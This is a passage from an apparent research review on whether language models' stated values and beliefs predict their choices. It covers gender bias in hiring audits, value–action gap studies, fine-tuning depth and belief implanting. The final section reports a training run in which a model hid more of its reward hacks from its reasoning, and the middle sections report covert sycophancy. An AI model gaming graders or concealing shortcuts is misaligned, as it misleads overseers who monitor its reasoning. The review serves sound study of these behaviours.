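The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be a different size in larger models. The main statistical tests were also run separately for each sex, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the wording affected women more than men. Still, two audits of the same models could reach opposite conclusions just because their job advertisements used different adjectives.

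A model's assigned personality can affect its choices even more. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi prompted Llama 3.1 to be disagreeable, it refused to choose in 64% of cases, often saying that choosing by gender was discriminatory. When it did choose, it picked the woman only 11% of the time. When prompted to be open to new experiences, it picked the woman 95% of the time. The standard version also followed employers' stated preferences, choosing a man for 87% of the advertisements that asked for men and a woman for 90% of those that asked for women. Part of an apparent preference may be an attempt to do what the employer seems to want.

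Models also differ from each other. Gemma and Qwen received the same advertisements and prompt, but one chose the woman about 93% of the time and the other about 18%. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, realistic detail widened the gaps between candidates but did not change their direction.

Hoffstedde and colleagues discuss a possibility they attribute to Rozado, that fine-tuning overcorrects for the preference for men in the text models first learned from. This would explain why a model might favour women when a task looks like a test of discrimination and follow the stereotype when it doesn't, as with the workshops. But it explains less well why Gemma and Qwen lean in opposite directions, and none of these audits compared a model before and after fine-tuning.

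### Which results concern leadership?

Most of this evidence is about hiring in general. Karvonen and Marks used mid-level IT jobs, and Gerszberg and colleagues averaged over many industries. A model that favours women for those jobs might still favour men for senior management. Role congruity theory predicts a similar pattern in people, who may see a woman as a good employee but a poor fit for leadership.

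Hoffstedde and colleagues ran the most direct résumé audit of a management post, that of finance manager. Women's names had an advantage of 0.21 standard deviations for that job, compared with 0.26 for secretary and 0.17 for nurse. If the models treated women as less suited to management, the advantage should have been clearly smaller for finance manager than for both of the traditionally female jobs. The models also gave women's names higher scores for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so the models don't seem to have been copying local practice.

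Other results favour men, but each has a plausible alternative explanation. In the Relative Decision Test, models made men the leaders, but the models were older and were forced to divide two roles. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose a man when an advertisement used managerial or supervisory words, and a woman when it mentioned motivating or mentoring. This fits the stereotype of men as bosses and women as supporters, but the study tested one small model and gave it no information about the candidates' experience.

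Keita and colleagues had their models suggest ten job titles for each résumé. The first title was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for the male versions, a significant difference in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. But some of the male versions contained phrases such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", and the models may have responded to these rather than to gender. The exact titles are even weaker evidence of bias, because in a small check, GPT-4o mini's top five suggestions for a man and a woman overlapped about as much as two lists it produced from the same prompt.

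Kitahara and Yamaguchi's assertive advertisements included senior posts such as regional director, so job rank could have caused the fall in women's scores. When they showed the models only the job titles, the effect was no longer significant. When they showed only the descriptions, women's scores still fell by 0.69 points. The models seem to have reacted more to the assertive language employers often use to describe leadership than to the seniority of the post.

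None of these experiments had a model judge the same act of leadership, such as dismissing an employee or overruling a committee, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. They therefore don't show whether models share the other prejudice in role congruity theory, the tendency to judge assertive behaviour more harshly when it comes from a woman.

### What a mismatch shows

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both the mirrored-items test and the audit by Karvonen and Marks, so we can compare its words with its decisions. It rejected the claim that women are more effective managers, yet in one setting it chose women for interviews 10 to 11 points more often than men with the same résumés. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the claim was about managers and the jobs were in information technology. But someone who knew only Claude's answers would probably have wrongly predicted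 equal treatment. Claude had rejected the same claim about men more strongly, which was a hint, but one model is too few to show whether such differences in emphasis predict decisions.

The decisions don't agree with each other, so they can't simply be taken as what a model really thinks. Models gave women more interviews and higher scores than men with identical résumés, but most of the older models offered women lower salaries when they used the same résumés to decide whom to hire. Neither a hidden bias against women nor a hidden bias in their favour would explain both results. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could make a convincing case for either bias, depending on which one they ran.

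The preferences were often quite steady within a single task. Every model in the study by Keita and colleagues estimated higher salaries for the men's versions, and women's names scored higher for every type of job in the Japanese study. This counts against the hypothesis that models have no stable tendencies. But if models had a general disposition to treat men and women alike, the names should have made no difference. A narrow trained response on top of an old stereotype should have led them to favour men as leaders, which the finance manager results contradict. The evidence better fits a collection of narrower dispositions, such as tendencies to score women slightly higher on identical résumés and to estimate lower salaries for them.

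## How well do stated values predict choices in general?

Claude Sonnet 4's answers about managers would have predicted its interview decisions poorly. People show similar mismatches, and psychologists have spent decades studying when to expect them.

In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere described his travels around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, yet only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses they visited turned them away. When LaPiere later asked these businesses by letter whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. But the letter and the visit were different tests, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk, and the letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the clerk was dealing with a friendly couple travelling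 with a white professor.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed the research in 1977 and concluded that attitudes predict behaviour much better when both concern the same action and the same target. For example, someone's opinion of recycling their bottles this Friday is a better guide to whether they will do it than their opinion of environmental protection, which is a poor guide.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite reviews in which people's broad personality traits rarely correlate with a particular behaviour above 0.20, while the intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47. Squaring these figures shows that traits rarely account for more than about 4% of the variation in behaviour, while intentions account for about 22%. A chat model whose general values correlated with its choices at 0.2 would therefore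 be about as consistent as a person, and the weak correlation would not show that it was insincere.

### Broad traits and specific intentions

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 chat models standard questionnaires about personality and self-control. They then measured the models' behavior in a card game about risk, a word association test of stereotyping, two tests of honesty about their own confidence, and a test of sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). For each trait and task, they checked whether the link went in the same direction as in people. For example, people with more self-control tend to stereotype less. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and only 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

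Matching the human pattern is a demanding standard because a model's traits could predict its behaviour in a consistent but different way. The share of significant links was in fact well above the 5% or so expected by chance. Some of the largest models also did better, with links in the human direction 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, although only Qwen's result was clearly above chance. A second experiment casts more doubt on self-descriptions. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to users changed little.

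The questionnaires covered broad traits, which predict single acts poorly in people as well. Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team included many of the same researchers, therefore compared broad questions with specific ones in 11 models. A broad item was "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a specific one was about whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. They ran each model under about 54 combinations of instructions and randomness settings to test whether those that produced stronger intentions also produced more of the matching behaviour.

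Answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour much more strongly, at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the best broad traits. But the models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, so they could see what they had just said. In separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy but remained for honesty and word association.

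The word association task is the closest to gender, and its correlation was −0.59, which means that a model made more stereotyped pairings when it had expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal, but an employer who trusted the model's stated intention would still have made the wrong prediction. The researchers leave this task out of their headline average of 0.40, which falls to 0.25 when it is included.

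### Values and everyday dilemmas

Values such as loyalty or equality are also much more general than any single choice. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 values in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic, such as work in India. Each model rated how much it agreed with a value and, in a separate prompt, chose between an action written to express the value and one written to reject it.

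The researchers describe the gap between words and actions as substantial. Their main score, F1, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet each model's words and actions disagreed in only 14 to 19% of cases. Both results can be true because of how F1 works. If B is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both in words and in action, and M is the number of mismatches, then

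F1 = 2B / (2B + M).

The formula ignores cases in which the model endorsed the value both times, which were the large majority. For GPT-4o mini, M was 1,144 out of 7,392, so an F1 of 0.56 implies that B was about 740, which leaves about 5,500 cases in which the model endorsed the value both times. Cohen's kappa, which counts both kinds of match, would be about 0.47 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So GPT-4o mini's stated values were a moderately good guide to its choices.

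The wording of the actions may explain some of the remaining mismatches. In one example, a model rejected "social power" but picked an action in which a manager makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Someone could easily choose that without valuing dominance, because it describes ordinary management. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the actions, they judged 88% correct. If the other 12% did not express the intended value, they could account for much of a 14 to 19% mismatch rate.

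Gu, Wang and Han's *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in concrete versions of each. For each question, the study estimated how often a model favoured a principle across ten paraphrases, and how often it chose the option that fitted that principle in the concrete cases. The average difference between the two rates was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 a complete reversal. On equality and fairness it was smaller, at 0.203 and 0.248. The study excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

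In some of these pairs, the general question and the concrete one test different principles. One general question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. The concrete version begins "The nurse walked into the room" and makes the model choose between "she" and "he", without the option of "they". Most nurses are women, so "she" is a reasonable guess. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to calling such forced choices gender bias, and also to prompts that cast the model as a person, such as Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000 a year.

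The prompts about Peter show how much a name can matter. As Peter, GPT-4.1 chose a very attractive woman over one who earned more, but as Kate, with the same looks and income, it chose the higher-earning man. It explained the second choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender. But, as with the word pairings, it may only have been predicting what people typically do.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 47 people. Both groups filled in a questionnaire on ten basic values, then chose among four responses to dilemmas from Reddit. In one dilemma, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old son will visit his father's new partner, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options include insisting on being consulted and proposing a meeting to revisit the agreement.

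Stated and chosen values correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so the models look about as inconsistent as people. These figures are imprecise because each comes from only ten values. A single correlation of 0.32 from ten points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79.

The models made almost identical choices, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair, and their average choices matched the people's just as closely. One likely reason is that some options were better advice. Proposing a meeting, for example, is sensible whether a person cares most about tradition, security or independence. If the models chose partly on the quality of the options, even a model that firmly held its stated values would often choose against them.

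### When the model may say "it depends"

All of these value comparisons limit what a model can choose, and a model with no preference still has to pick something. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in 24 models. It used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

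To rank a model's stated priorities, the researchers asked it which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. They asked this about every pair of values, in five wordings. To rank the priorities shown in its choices, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which it is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each dilemma had two possible actions, each labelled with the values that support it. When the model picked an action, the values behind it scored a win and the values behind the other action scored a loss. The researchers converted these results into ratings with Elo, the system used to rate chess players, and then ranked the values from 1 to 16.

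They compared the two rankings with Spearman's ρ, the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. If there are n values, no ties, and d is the difference between a value's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

When the models had to take a side in both the stated part and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then let models answer "equal" or "it depends" in the stated part only, and dropped those answers before making the ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama and also rose for most other models. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

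An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the model's priorities. Suppose a model firmly ranks creativity below truthfulness, protection and privacy, but has no general preference among those three, so each gets the average of their ranks. In dilemmas, its choices still put creativity last, but details of the cases put truthfulness first, protection second and privacy third.

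| Value | Stated, forced | Stated, neutral allowed | Chosen, forced | Chosen, neutral allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Protection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

In the forced version of the stated part, the model has to rank three values that it rates equally, and it happens to put privacy first and truthfulness third. These ranks differ from those in its forced choices by 2, 0, 2 and 0, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(4 × 15) = 0.2. If the model can answer "equal", its stated ranking reflects only its firm judgement about creativity, and the correlation with the same forced choices rises to about 0.77.

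Suppose the model can also answer "it depends" in the dilemmas, and does so in all but two. It favours creativity over strict truthfulness in one, about a bedtime story, and privacy over protection in the other. These two unusual cases then determine the whole ranking of its choices, and the correlation between that ranking and its stated priorities falls to about −0.58.

Something similar happened in the experiment, where 48% to 100% of answers in the stated part were neutral, depending on the model. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers, but a model with 90% would still have a ranking based on only a tenth of its cases, which are probably not typical.

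The figure of 0.7 therefore shows only that the priorities Llama states firmly are a good guide to its choices when it has to choose. In this version of the test, more capable models also tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. Neither of the other versions showed such a trend. The low figures under full freedom do not show that models act against their values, because discarding neutral answers removed most of the evidence about their choices. Mahajan and colleagues themselves recommend analysing those answers.

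They also added each model's stated ranking of values to its standing instructions before the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match its stated values less well, and did so consistently for Claude models. The reminder should have improved the match if models had merely lost track of their values in a complicated story. The instructions may have been too demanding, since they required the model to follow a strict order of 16 values when it had rated many of the pairs as equal or dependent on circumstances.

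### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists use the term revealed preference for a preference inferred from what someone chooses, not from what they say. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that studies like that of Gu and colleagues do not measure revealed preferences. If a prompt tells a model that it controls a runaway trolley, the model has little reason to believe that anyone is on the track, so its answer is another, more detailed statement about what one ought to do.

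Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words alphabetically. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the creative task required an equally long answer, so a preference for shorter answers does not fully explain their choices. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to long, tedious tasks, although this trend was not statistically significant among the nine models that did not reason before answering.

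In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set based on Quora. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids disappointing the user by answering a different question. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the models themselves judged which questions had unwelcome answers, and they often disagreed.

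Few people would predict this result from developers' published principles, which favour honesty and helpfulness. But Wang and colleagues did not ask the models whether they minded tedious work or unwelcome truths, so the experiments do not measure whether the models' choices differ from their stated attitudes.

Their objection to hypothetical cases applies most strongly to *Mind the Gap*, where the model only imagines monitoring a clinical trial, and to the value-action study, where it chooses between descriptions of actions it will never take. The objection is weaker for the Reddit dilemmas. People ask chat models for advice about their families, so recommending a response is close to what a model does in ordinary use, even if real users seldom offer four options. The objection hardly applies to the sycophancy test in *The Personality Illusion*, which measures whether a model actually drops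 its answer when a user disagrees.

Making a model do the task it chooses ensures that the choice determines what the model does next, which a trolley problem does not. But this too is only a partial solution. A person who chooses a dull job in an experiment gives up time they could have spent on something else, but nobody knows whether a model gives up anything by sorting 160 words.

Two other studies measured preferences and behaviour in separate conversations, so the models could not just repeat their earlier answers. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute had five models rank 72 possible recipients of donations. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice to users about where to donate. The models also refused more often to give advice when they liked the recipients less. Ajzen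 and Fishbein's principle would predict such a close match, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question.

The preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to a recipient they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its most and least preferred recipients. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or programming, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

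*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found a similar result for writing quality. Seven models compared pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and the resulting rankings predicted 94% of their further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition whose winning entry would supposedly fund one of these outcomes. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better writing that the judges could recognize.

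A model may have sincere priorities and still not work harder for them, particularly if training has taught it to help every user equally well. It may also doubt that the prize is real. The question remains open, since *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Preferences can also vary with the kind of choice. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference tests than in strategic games.

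### From general values to leadership

"Men and women are equally effective managers" is a general statement, while shortlisting one of two applicants is a single act. Even a person who sincerely believed the statement would sometimes make choices it did not predict, so Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in some interview decisions is weak evidence that its stated view was insincere. It would be fairer to compare each decision with what the model says, in a separate conversation, about how it would treat two equally qualified applicants for that job.

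The effect of neutral answers is a reason to be cautious about tests that force a model to choose between a man and a woman. Letting the model answer "either" would help, but only if the researcher reports those answers. If a model answered "either" in 95 cases out of 100 and chose the man in the other five, dropping the neutral answers would make it look as if the model always favors men.

Most of the "behaviour" in this literature is text about imagined cases, including the workshop task, since Julia and Ben exist only in the prompt. Résumé audits are closer to real use because they test the scores and interview decisions an employer would receive from the model. The donation results suggest that a preference for male or female leaders would also be easiest to see in recommendations of this kind. A model could recommend men more often and still write equally good references for women, so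 an evaluator who checked only the references could miss the preference.

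## Does fine-tuning change the model or only its answers?

If fine-tuning changes how a model behaves as well as what it says about women managers, what it says should help predict its choices. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same tests before and after fine-tuning and seeing which results change.

The simplest comparison is between a base model and the chat model built from it. Meta publishes both versions of many Llama models. The two versions first learned from the same text, so any difference between them must come from the later training. Researchers can also fine-tune a base model themselves and test copies saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints, to see whether two measures change together or only one changes.

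But base models are bad at answering test questions. A base model may follow a question with another question instead of an answer, and when it does pick an option, it may do so almost at random. If a base model agrees with half of a list of stereotyped statements and its chat version agrees with none, fine-tuning may have removed a prejudice, or the base model may have been choosing at random.

### Stereotypes during training

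In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested both direct statements and associations at checkpoints. They used the base versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

They trained each one on pairs of replies to make the less harmful reply in each pair more likely, and tested it every 100 training steps.

For the implicit test, the model received the sentence "___ relates to X as ___ relates to Y", where X might be a career word and Y a family word. It filled the blanks from a shuffled list of ten words, five for each group. An answer counted as stereotyped only if both blanks followed the stereotype. For the explicit test, the researchers filled in the blanks to match men with careers and women with families, and the model rated its agreement on a five-point scale.

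As training went on, the models agreed with fewer stereotyped statements, and the 3-billion-parameter model ended up agreeing with almost none. The implicit scores, however, stayed within a steady range. One would expect this if fine-tuning changed the models' answers about stereotypes but not their associations.

But the researchers stopped training once one kind of bias had nearly disappeared, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have changed the associations too. A score that doesn't change is also hard to interpret in models this small. A model that filled the blanks with two of the ten words at random would follow the stereotype about 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). If a tested model's score stayed near that level, there may have been no association for training to remove.

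Zhao and colleagues also tested six finished chat models. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers on two gender tests, one about careers and families and the other about jobs that mostly men or mostly women do.

| Model | Career, implicit | Career, explicit | Jobs, implicit | Jobs, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.94 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
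| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The gap between the two kinds of test is large in every model, but the figures include no base models, so they can't show what fine-tuning contributed. The explicit statements are also a poor measure of endorsement, because they use phrases such as "is associated with", and someone who opposes a stereotype can still agree that it exists. The jobs came from American employment statistics, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with 55% of the statements about them may reflect facts about who does the work.

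In a separate experiment, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had an explicit score of 0.03 and an implicit score of 0.72. The chat version scored 0.21 and 0.68, averaged over all six stereotypes in the study. If both sets of figures cover the same stereotypes, the chat version agreed with more stereotyped statements than the base version did, the reverse of what happened in the small models. The base model may have held milder views, or it may just have chosen "agree" less often. Either way, we can't conclude from a low explicit score that fine-tuning produced it.

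### When fine-tuning increased the stereotyped pairings

In one comparison, a model's associations were more stereotyped after fine-tuning. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave 9,232 prompts to the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B. The prompts concerned stereotypes of Black people as bad, guilty or armed, and came in closely matched pairs, one implicit and one explicit. In an implicit prompt, the model had to write "black" after one of two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and "white" after the other. In the matching explicit prompt, it had to say whether it agreed that "black" was more related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet".

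The base model gave biased answers to 49.6% of the explicit prompts, and the chat model to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, the share of biased pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A model with no bias would score about 50% on the pairings, since it had to assign the negative word to one of two groups. Guessing would also produce about the base model's 49.6% on the explicit prompts, so the fall to 8.1% may come more from learning to disagree than from losing a prejudice.

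The chat model's biased pairings may reflect associations with the colors black and white rather than with race, so they don't establish that fine-tuning taught the model to hide its racism while making it worse. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the biased pairings fell to 38.5%. That is below 50%, so if the model completed the pairings, it gave the bad words to the White names more often. When the prompt instead told the model to consider black and white "purely as colors", the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation.

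### Reading a word's meaning inside the model

These results suggest that the chat model treated "black" and "white" as colours unless the prompt pointed to race. Sun and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one prompt into another to see what information that part carries.

They ran a model on one of the pairing prompts and saved its activations for "black" or "white" at a particular layer. They also asked the model "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color" and recorded the probability of each answer. The word "something" was a placeholder, chosen because it made the two answers about equally likely. They then asked the question again, replacing the activations for "something" with the saved ones. The rest of the network processed the question as if "something" had the meaning that "black" or "white" had in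 the pairing prompt. If that meaning was racial, the answer "race" should have become more likely.

The researchers repeated this with activations from every layer. For each answer they calculated

ΔP(answer) = average over layers of [P_patched(answer) − P_baseline(answer)],

and combined the two results into a "race-blind score":

score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race).

A positive score means that the copied activations pushed the model towards "color", and a negative score means that they pushed it towards "race".

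| Words in the prompt | Chat, implicit | Chat, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same, described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Racial names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

On the implicit prompts, the chat model's score for "black" and "white" was almost identical to its score when the prompt described them as colours. Names gave a strongly negative score, so the model could represent race. Together, these results are good evidence that it mostly didn't represent race for "black" and "white".

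The evidence that fine-tuning caused the colour reading is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's scores near zero as awareness of both meanings. But the base model also scored near zero for names like DeShawn, which have no colour meaning. It may have been bad at answering the question about race and colour, in which case the patching would reveal little about how it read any word.

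Another method, in which the model describes its own activations in words, gives the claim some support. On implicit prompts, the chat model produced about 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. But it also produced 60% fewer on explicit prompts, so fine-tuning may have reduced talk of race in general, not only where the words were ambiguous.

The patching also used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter model's associations were surprising because its explicit answers were unbiased, but the 8-billion-parameter chat version still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts.

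To test whether reading "black" and "white" as colours affected the pairings, the researchers took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the smaller chat model did the implicit test. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the insertion worked best in the early layers. The colour reading therefore seems to be part of the cause, though the rate was still well above the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

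Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial had a larger effect, reducing biased pairings to 42.4%. But the examples also taught the model about societal biases. One explained that Black and White leaders often face different expectations because of them. Such examples might make the model more careful by teaching it to look for discrimination, regardless of how it interprets "black".

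Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race activates the model's safety training, so the training has no effect when the model misses the racial meaning. This is compatible with the résumé experiment, in which editing out the directions for race and gender made decisions fairer. There, the names had already made the candidates' race and sex clear, and both were influencing the model's choices.

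### Hidden racism and gendered words

Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the model used the word for a colour. This standard is reasonable for judging harm, since a reader who sees "black" next to "guilty" may be hurt whatever the cause, but it is a poor way to find out how a model would treat a Black person. English links black with guilt and white with innocence in many phrases about colour, and a model could learn those links without applying them to people.

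The 91.4% figure therefore doesn't establish that fine-tuning made Llama 3 covertly more racist. The model may still be racially biased, since the result with names suggests a lean in the other direction, as in the résumé audits where models favoured Black candidates.

Words for men and women, such as "woman" and "Julia", don't also name colours, and Sun and colleagues themselves say that gender is "not a case of polysemy" (one word with several meanings). If misreading the words were the main reason for stereotyped pairings, gender tests should produce few of them. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests, five of the six chat models gave stereotyped answers on careers at least 74% of the time.

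Their race test is a useful comparison because it could identify people by Black and White names. In all six models, race had the lowest implicit score of the six stereotypes, between 0.27 and 0.46. Models seem to become cautious when race is clearly signaled, but they still give a woman the family words when gender is.

One possible reason is that the race test pairs people with good and bad words, while the career test uses words like "salary" and "wedding", which are not insulting. Safety training may reduce hostile pairings more than stereotyped ones. If so, a leadership test that used "stupid" and "brilliant" might produce more balanced pairings than one that used "supporter" and "leader", even though the second test is closer to an employer's decisions.

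### How far the training reaches

Fine-tuning can also change one part of a reply much more than another. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this in early Llama and Gemma models. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared what the base and chat versions predicted at each point in the answer. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

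D = Σ P_chat(w) log[P_chat(w) / P_base(w)],

where the sum runs over every possible next word or word fragment w. D is zero when the two models make the same predictions and grows as they diverge.

The chat model's predictions differed from the base model's much more over the first few words of the harmful answer than later on. At the start, the chat model assigned a high probability to a refusal, and Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its own replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because people who write example refusals for training put the refusal first, and because a model that always refuses immediately leaves the reward process little to correct later in the reply.

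If training on gender works the same way, it may mainly affect the "no" at the beginning of an answer about women managers. The rest of the answer could still be egalitarian, because even a base model tends to continue a paragraph consistently with its opening. But scoring a résumé out of ten doesn't need such an opening, so training that mostly adjusts openings might hardly affect the score.

Later work shows that developers can make the change reach further into a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), average suppression of unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 of the reply was 9.0 with a staged training method and 3.3 with the standard one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its own method spreads the change over an assessment the model writes before deciding how to respond.

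A model's internal state may also contain information that its predictions don't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart in those activations as the reply grew longer. All of this work concerns harmful requests, though, and a model could treat stereotypes differently.

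The best evidence that fine-tuning can change more than answers comes from experiments that teach models false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B, for example, that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They judged how deeply the model believed each claim by whether it used the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it kept to the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations resembled those for true statements (internal representation).

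The generality tests for the cake claim included having the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, or had another model argue with it for four turns. The internal test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones based on the model's activations.

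Stating the claim in the model's instructions made the model use it in related tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the network directly did poorly on almost every test. The most successful method was fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. The model then usually applied the claim and defended it in argument, and longer reasoning rarely made it abandon the claim.

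Even with this method, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law called the law false when told to criticise a text that contained it, although it used the law to solve physics problems. A stricter probe could also distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, since the artificial documents may themselves leave detectable traces in the model.

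The variety of the documents was a major reason the claims spread to new tasks. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked less well. Similarly, in the blackmail experiments, examples that closely resembled the tests changed the model less than conversations about ethics did. By the same reasoning, training on thousands of rephrased statements that women manage as well as men might do little to change who gets the management workshop, while articles, case studies and employment records that take this equality for granted might do more.

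Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs and say that implanting moral beliefs may be different. The claim that women and men are equally effective managers is at least partly factual, and it is much more plausible than a new law of gravity. A commitment to treat applicants fairly is less like the beliefs they tested.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

Fine-tuning can also make a model's words less informative about its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which the grader (the system that scores the model's output) could see the model's written reasoning. Training therefore put direct pressure on that reasoning. Google studied how this affected reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without properly doing the task.

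According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacks less often.

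If signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, a model that began with 100 hacks would have ended with about 126. Hacks it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The main change was that the model mentioned a smaller share of its hacks, and it did not hack any less.

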